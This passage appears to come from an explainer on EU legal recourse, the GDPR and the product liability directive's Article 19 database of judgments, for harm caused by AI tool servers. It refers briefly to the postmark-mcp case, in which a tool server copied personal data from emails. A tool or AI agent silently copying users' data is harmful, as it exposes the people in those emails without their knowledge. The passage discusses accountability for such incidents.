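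The GDPR already applies, so a data protection authority could investigate a tool server that copies personal data. In the `postmark-mcp` case, Koi named no affected organisation, so anyone whose data was in the copied emails will find it hard to know that they have a claim. For product liability, Article 19 of the directive requires member states to publish final judgments from their appeal and highest courts, and the Commission to collect them in a public database, where deployers will be able to look for the first decisions on tool servers.
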